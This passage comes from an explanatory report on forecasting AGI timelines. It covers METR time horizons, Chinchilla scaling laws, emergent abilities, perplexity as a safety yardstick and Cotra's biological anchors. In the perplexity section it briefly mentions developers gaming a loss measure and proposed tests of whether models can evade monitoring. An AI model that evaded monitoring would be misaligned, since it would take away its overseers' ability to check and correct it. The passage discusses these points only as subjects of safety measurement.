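|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
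| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from November 2026, models would become able to finish tasks that take a person a month of work in about September 2027 at the fast rate and in mid-2028 at the slow one. Kwa and colleagues had projected late 2028 to early 2031. Progress since then has been fast enough that even a return to the old, slower rate would now get models there before late 2028.

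A work-month horizon would not by itself make a model AGI. Under OpenAI's economic definition, the model's ability would also have to extend beyond software to most other valuable work, including work that no program can grade. A 50% success rate would also have to be good enough. It may be when failures do little harm and are easy to spot, but an employer who can't tell a bad month's work from a good one needs a much higher rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that ratio holds, models would need another 2.3 doublings to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, which makes the wait about 18 months at the fast rate and 35 at the slow one.

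On the other hand, a system might not need a work-year horizon to do most of a job. METR counts only work that can't be split into independent pieces, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. Much of an accountant's yearly work consists of separate pieces, though someone still has to keep track of the client. Other definitions of AGI are harder to connect with either target. The tasks barely test vision, since most involve only text, and they don't measure how much training a model needed, which matters under Chollet's definition.

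The dates also depend on growth staying exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fits its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would eventually rise even faster. But growth that later levels off also looks exponential at first, so the data cannot show when a slowdown might come.

### Software tasks and ordinary work

Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR accepts that this limits what the figure means. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. In a field where the horizon is a thousandth as long as in software, AI would be ten doublings behind. If that field improved as quickly as software, reaching software's current horizon would take three years at the fast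 rate and nearly six at the slow one.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation is novel or requires real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. METR replies that models improved about equally fast on the messier and the tidier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points in about two years. This is good evidence against a plateau at moderate messiness, but the study had no tasks as messy as writing a research paper.

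METR's contractors also come to each task without any background. When they fixed problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio of contractor to maintainer time applied to the newer tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who already knew the project. METR compares its figures to what a new hire or a freelancer could do. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on research work delegated to AI inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than METR's trend suggests.

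### How precise the figures are

The original suite had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only six between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and argued that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

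Adding more long tasks narrowed the margins of error, but they were still wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to 13 months of progress at the fast rate. The interval is wide because a model that passes nearly every task has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Details of the calculation then affect the estimate more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical method in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

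METR argues in its defence that the growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If its tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between an old model and a new one changes little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed more. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who might have succeeded if they had kept going. Taking failed attempts into account lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

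Even an error of that size would move each projected date by only about four months at the fast growth rate or eight at the slow one. The choice of rate matters more, because the two rates give dates 21 months apart for when AI can finish tasks that take a person a year of work. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias that would affect the rate itself. If METR gave the harder tasks to better people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

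Another objection is that doublings of the time horizon are not all equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed results from 26 AIs. They estimated how hard each task was for the AIs and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But extrapolating to a work-year assumes that each doubling will take as long as the last one. A work-year is far longer than the tasks they studied, and no data yet exist for tasks of that length, where difficulty could rise faster or slower than it has so far.

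### Tasks that require judgment

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Some of METR's other tasks have no automatic score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

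These results suggest a weakness in deciding what is worth doing and in recognising whether it has gone well. An earlier test suggested the same. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

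Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation, since it works best when a computer can check each attempt immediately. But it may take months to learn whether a research direction was the right choice. Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore weak evidence about how soon AI could run a company or plan a research programme.

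Models are improving at judgment too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than usefulness. Two ratings a year apart also don't give a growth rate that anyone could use to predict a date. Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain hard to establish. Experts have to grade each attempt by hand, and the quality of a long-term decision may not be clear until long after the test.

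## Scaling laws and abilities that appear suddenly

A time-horizon trend relates AI's ability to the date, which gives a forecaster little basis for guessing when the trend will end. Scaling laws instead relate a model's error in predicting text to the resources used to train it. Companies plan those resources years ahead, and Sarma and colleagues count the regularity of scaling laws among the inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value. But nobody knows how small the error must be before a system counts as AGI.

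### What the formula predicts

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 1/7, the loss is ln 7, or about 1.95. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

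Scaling laws for language models date from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2020. They found that loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, training text or computation, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling a model's size lowered its loss by about 5% if text and computation weren't in short supply. The exact shape of the network made little difference.

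Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this work in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training text. The published fit gave the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

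The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, and raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520. The formula then predicts

L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

which is a perplexity of about 7. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, was four times as large but trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Both models used about the same computation, so the formula implies that DeepMind had made Gopher too big for the amount of text. Chinchilla did turn out to be the better model. It scored 67.5% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60%.

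Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP (arithmetic operations on real numbers). For Chinchilla, that comes to 5.9 × 10²³. With ten times the computation, split evenly between a larger model and more text, the predicted loss falls from 1.94 to 1.86. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.81. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

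The published constants were slightly wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered the data from the original paper's graphs and found that the published formula didn't fit the data well. The software that Hoffmann's team used to fit the constants had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They give nearly the same losses as the old values for models that already existed, including 1.97 for Chinchilla, but the part of Chinchilla's loss that more resources could still remove shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16.

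The constants also describe only one way of building models, and developers keep finding better ways. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that each year hardware per dollar improves 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to a tenfold increase in "effective compute". A forecaster who looks only at FLOP misses the gains from better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many outsiders had assumed that training them took far more.

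### The missing link between loss and AGI

A company that knows its computing budget can predict its next model's loss fairly well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Turning such a forecast into a date for AGI also requires knowing which loss corresponds to AGI.

Human performance can't be used to set the loss that would mark AGI. People are worse at predicting the next token than even small language models from 2020, as Buck Shlegeris and colleagues showed in 2022. AI therefore passed people on this measure years ago, and hardly anyone thinks that was AGI. Nobody has worked out in advance which abilities come with which loss, either. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted where on that scale each capability would fall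 (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

The most careful attempt to supply the missing number is the Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed at Epoch AI in 2023. It starts from a judge who must decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. Suppose a model could write research papers that even a perfect judge could not tell from those of human scientists. Its results would have to be as sound as the scientists', or the judge could identify the model's papers by their errors. Such a model could therefore do at least the part of a scientist's job that ends up on paper.

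Loss determines how long the judge needs. When the judge reads a text by a person, each token adds L − E, on average, to the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote it. Starting from even odds,

tokens needed ≈ ln(odds the judge wants) ÷ (L − E)

A judge who wants odds of 9 to 1 needs evidence totaling ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. With Hoffmann's constants, Chinchilla's L − E is 0.25, so about nine tokens are enough. To keep the same judge from reaching those odds over a short paper of 5,000 tokens, a model would need an L − E below about 0.00044.

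The formula can then be solved for the computation required, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | FLOP needed for a 5,000-token paper |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann's published constants, perfect judge | about 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| Corrected constants, perfect judge | about 10³⁸ |
| Corrected constants, judge who needs 50 times as much text | about 4 × 10²⁸ |

Correcting the fit lowers the requirement more than 3,000-fold. Replacing the perfect judge with a more human one, as Barnett and Besiroglu's method allows, lowers it by another factor of more than a billion. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP, the wait would be roughly 16 years under the original requirement, 12 with the corrected fit, and 3 with both changes. The result depends most on how much slower a human expert is than a perfect judge of scientific papers, which no one has measured.

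Even with a perfect judge, the method assumes that the formula holds for models roughly a hundred million times larger than any it was fitted to, and that enough text exists to train them. It also assumes that a finished paper shows the skill that went into it, although papers mostly leave out the failed attempts. But a machine can do a job well without doing it the way a person would. A calculator, for example, is easy to tell from a schoolchild because its answers are always right. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat their result as an upper limit on the computation needed. That limit may lie anywhere between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range compatible with almost any view about how near AGI is. Other forecasters instead look for a threshold based on the computing power of the human brain.

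### Sudden jumps and how tests are scored

Even if loss falls smoothly, particular abilities may not improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply from that size. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing, but neither the largest GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did.

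Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the sudden jump became a steady improvement.

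Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right, models that improved from 50% to 70% accuracy per step would appear to make almost no progress on the whole task. The next few models would then seem to acquire the ability suddenly. Small tests strengthen this illusion. At 60% accuracy per step, a model has a 55% chance of solving none of 100 such problems, and the tester might conclude that it can't solve them.

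The scoring rule that creates the jump may still be the one that matters in practice, because a user who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with only nine of its ten digits right. The effect on the world would then be sudden even if the underlying improvement was gradual. It is also easier to find a smooth measure after an ability has appeared than to know beforehand which measure to watch.

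Some jumps remain even when the scoring gives partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which plotted scores against loss for models of different sizes. On some tasks, small and large models alike scored no better than guessing until their loss fell below about the same value. If this holds widely, researchers can use loss to predict when a model will gain an ability, but only after they have seen another model cross the threshold.

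Researchers have since become better at predicting test scores, at least for familiar tests. Predicting accuracy on multiple-choice questions requires predicting the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 10% to 20%, but raises its probability for one of the wrong answers from 5% to 25%, it still picks the wrong answer. By late 2025, researchers had also fitted simple formulas that predict accuracy on several popular tests directly from training computation. They had checked these formulas on models of up to 17 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones, and only for abilities that those models already had to some degree.

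Genewein and colleagues conclude that scaling laws have predicted improvement well over a limited range but that simple ones sometimes break down. These breakdowns matter a great deal for judging how near AGI is. Suppose that three generations of models have scored zero at running a small business for a month. If that ability arrives in a jump, a forecaster would see zeros whether the jump was one generation away or ten. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, so the flat trend is only weak evidence that the ability is far off. If the ability builds up gradually, scores on the separate steps should already be rising. If those scores are flat too, the forecaster has better reason to expect a long wait.

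The possibility of jumps doesn't justify expecting one soon. Scores of zero are weak evidence about whether an ability is near or far off, so a forecaster who believes in jumps should widen the range of plausible dates in both directions. She should also be careful when a score rises sharply, because ordinary progress can look like a breakthrough. In the table, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% more than triples the success rate on the whole task.

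### Practice and longer reasoning

Hoffmann's formula covers only pretraining. Since 2024, developers have also put much more computation into reinforcement learning (practice on scored tasks) and into letting models reason at length before they answer.

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Its accuracy on a school mathematics competition rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation used, both in training and in reasoning. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore added about the same number of points.

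Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied the returns to practice in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. A curve with a ceiling described their results:

success rate = S₀ + (S₁ − S₀) / (1 + (M/C)^k)

S₀ is the success rate before practice, S₁ is the ceiling, C is the computation spent on practice, M is the value of C that gives half the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, spending ten times M gives 91% of the gain and spending a hundred times M gives 99%, after which more practice of the same kind adds almost nothing. But different training recipes had different ceilings, so a developer who reaches one can look for a better recipe or harder tasks.

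In practice, the gains have been large. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 130 and GPT-5 scoring 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI later found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Another measure, WeirdML, which is based on unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers hadn't focused on in training. Its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected.

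Extra reasoning also helps unevenly, since Kelly and colleagues found a large benefit in mathematics and almost none in vision.

It is unclear whether the faster trend can last. The forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that spending on reinforcement learning was quickly catching up with spending on pretraining, which would move the long-term trend in time horizons forward by less than a year and then stop helping. In a November 2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that each leading company had sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. If each company gets one such boost when it adopts large-scale reinforcement learning, the faster trend isn't a sign that progress will keep accelerating.

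But pretraining has also sped up, and reinforcement learning can't be the direct cause because it comes after pretraining. The evidence for this speedup is in figures OpenAI released in November 2026.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Developers could agree on a series of limits and promise not to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models.

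Pachocki argues for this measure on the grounds that most modern AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to compress text. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a good predictor can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. For example, a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. A model with a lower loss can therefore store the same text in less space, which requires it to have learned more of the patterns in the text, including facts and chains of reasoning.

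OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

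Part of the acceleration could be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early trend look too flat, but it can't explain a sudden fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that newer models may do better on this sample because developers now train them on more code. OpenAI also says the sample is small.

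Someone who tracks only loss could conclude that AI has stalled when it has improved a lot. In the same figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, whose team published the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He called loss an excellent research tool, released Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He also argued that loss would make a poor limit on its own, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the numbers he used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index.

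| Model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's data) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by as much as 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, yet their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't show that its ability is limited.

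He also objected that developers could easily game the measure, and that a cap on pretraining might push them to pretrain smaller models and then use more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example of gaming. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, but it could otherwise have any level of capability. Even honest figures from two companies aren't directly comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan would rather combine an index of finished models' capabilities with tests of whether they can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

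Ivanov's post estimates how much of the progress in AI models is not reflected in their perplexity. It covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts their scores on the capabilities index from the perplexity of the pretrained model and the release date. Together these explain 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in perplexity. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code, which makes Ord's explanation for OpenAI's figures less likely. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

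This makes it harder still to predict the date of AGI from a scaling law. Even if someone discovered the loss at which today's methods produce AGI, better methods would produce it at a higher loss a year later. If Ivanov's estimate carries over to the best models, this rise in the loss threshold accounts for about half of recent progress.

Loss can still be used to test the claim that pretraining has run out of room, which was a common view in 2025. People who held that view would not have expected OpenAI's loss to start falling seven times as fast. Unless the measurements turn out to be badly flawed, they should now think AGI is more likely to be near than they did before.

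### Whether scaling is enough

The larger dispute is whether more computation, more data and steady refinement of current methods will lead to AGI without a fundamentally new idea. Most respondents to a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Genewein and colleagues leave the question open. They think effective compute could grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, but current methods could also reach their limits by then. Exponential growth in computation might bring anything from linear to exponential growth in ability.

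A common argument against scaling concerns data efficiency, meaning how much experience a system needs to learn something. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, compares people with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have about 23 years of practice. Even on that assumption, which greatly overstates how much people practice, they learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast.

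Bouchard argues that no amount of scaling can make up for this. Some skills leave few records to learn from, such as psychotherapy, private negotiations or operating an obscure machine. Others keep changing, so a system has to adapt before much new data exists. Bouchard also cites Ord's calculation that repeating the increase developers had already made in reinforcement learning would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. On these grounds, Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand.

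The comparison with AlphaStar is less decisive than it looks, because a new human player already knows about armies, maps and bluffing, and has a brain that evolution shaped over millions of years, whereas AlphaStar started with nothing comparable. A company also has to train a model only once and can then run any number of copies. If AGI means doing most economically valuable work, inefficient training may not matter as long as someone can afford it. Inefficiency matters much more under Chollet's efficiency-based definition.

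Ord's figure assumes that methods stay as they were in 2025. Horizons on METR's software tasks have since grown from a few hours to as many as 27, and this took nowhere near that much electricity. The calculation rules out one crude way of continuing the trend, but not progress by more efficient methods.

One of Bouchard's main arguments is also out of date. In November 2025, Bouchard asked why no language model had ever produced a correct and new idea in any academic field, and took this as a sign that such models barely generalise beyond their training data. AI has since settled several famous open problems in mathematics. By the same reasoning, these results are evidence for scaling, though how strong is debatable, because a computer can check answers in mathematics but not in a field like psychotherapy.

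The claim about adapting to change has fared somewhat better. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 within a single session, with no further training, and needed fewer moves than people on nearly every level. So a model can learn quickly from what it has just seen, even if it learns slowly in training. But the rules of those games never change, and no opponent was studying Astra's habits. Bouchard reports that some top StarCraft players believe AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few hundred people it kept meeting had learned how to beat it. No one has yet shown that a current model can keep up over months with people who are learning how to beat it.

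Results on tasks that developers haven't trained for would do more to settle the dispute than another record in programming or mathematics. If scaling produces a general ability, scores on these tasks should accelerate along with scores on other tasks, even when the problems are unusual and allow few examples and only one attempt. If scaling mainly adds skills one at a time, scores on these tasks should lag until someone builds similar training tasks. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which fits the sceptics' prediction so far, but the evidence is weak because there was only a year of earlier data.

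## Comparing AI's computing power with the brain's

Scaling laws don't show how much computation AGI needs, so some forecasters start from the human brain. They estimate how much computation the brain does, work out how much it would take to train a comparable machine, and project when a developer could afford that much. The best-known forecast of this kind is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy.

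### How much computation the brain does

Cotra drew on Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task as well as the brain does. Carlsmith's main method counts signals between brain cells. A neuron sends electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Each arriving spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to send a spike of its own. The simplest model treats this as one addition, or one FLOP, so that

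FLOP per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **FLOP per second** | **10¹³** | **about 10¹⁵** | **10¹⁷** |

The number of neurons is fairly well known, but the range for each of the other quantities could span a factor of ten or a hundred. Many older estimates assumed that neurons fired about 100 times per second. Carlsmith thought this was far too high, because an average of even 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The amount of computation needed for each spike is harder to determine. A spike's effect on the receiving neuron changes over some milliseconds, and one engineer's estimate allows 40 FLOP to reproduce this.

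A more detailed simulation of the brain needs far more computing power. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a simulation would need 10¹⁵ FLOP per second if it tracked only populations of neurons, and 10⁴³ if it tracked single molecules. Most of that detail probably doesn't matter for thinking, but neuroscientists can't yet say which parts do. They have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but as of 2020 no one had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

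Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The 10¹⁵ estimate doesn't establish the minimum required. Carlsmith compared the question to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether a better design could use fewer.

By this estimate, the Fugaku supercomputer was already fast enough in 2020, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but nobody had software that would make it think like a person. Developers now create AI software by training it, so Cotra also had to estimate how much computation the training would take.

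### From a brain to a date

Cotra's report defined its target, "transformative AI", as a system whose many copies, running together, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could match people on most cognitive tests without meeting this economic standard.

The simplest way to estimate the training requirement is to count what a brain does while growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs

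10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

by the age of 32. Cotra set this anchor much higher, with a median of about 10²⁸. One reason was that engineered systems are often less efficient than natural ones. A low figure would also have implied a substantial chance that a system no bigger than AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, could transform the world.

Evolution produced the newborn's brain, so another anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm.

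The neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computation per second of experience as the brain. They use scaling laws to estimate how many training examples such a model needs. The computation needed for training also depends on the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Feedback is immediate when the model guesses a word but may take years when it plans a business strategy. The genome anchor assumes a model with similar computing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It also assumes very slow feedback.

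Epoch AI's summary of the report gives these medians, all assuming 2020 methods:

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three neural network anchors |
| Neural network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Neural network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
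| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

Turning a requirement into a date takes one more calculation. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The middle neural network anchor is 3 × 10¹¹ times as large. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At a constant rate, the wait would be

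log(3 × 10¹¹) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 21 years,

which gives a date of about 2041. Her overall forecast was later, partly because some anchors are far more expensive and partly because she expected growth to slow. For example, she assumed that no one would spend more than 1% of the largest economy's annual output on a training run. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

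In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. This roughly tripled the odds, from 0.18 to 0.54, so she was treating what she had learned as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her main reason was that she no longer thought the AI would need to do nearly all remote work. Automating most AI research would be enough, she now thought, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

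### Where the anchors stood in 2026

Effective compute grew much faster than Cotra had assumed. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her inputs with later data and finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation. Her largest error was about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year but which became about three times as efficient. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Replacing 3.6 with 10.7 in the calculation above cuts the wait from 21 years to 11 and moves the date from 2041 to 2031.

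Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't measure their progress towards it directly. Alexander explains that later research found efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like matching the 2012 classifier.

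Comparing today's models with the anchors requires the same adjustment for better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and growth of 3.6-fold a year in raw computation since GPT-3 would give about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Threefold gains in efficiency each year for six years multiply these figures by about 700. Training the largest models of 2026 with 2020 methods would therefore take very roughly 10²⁹ FLOP.

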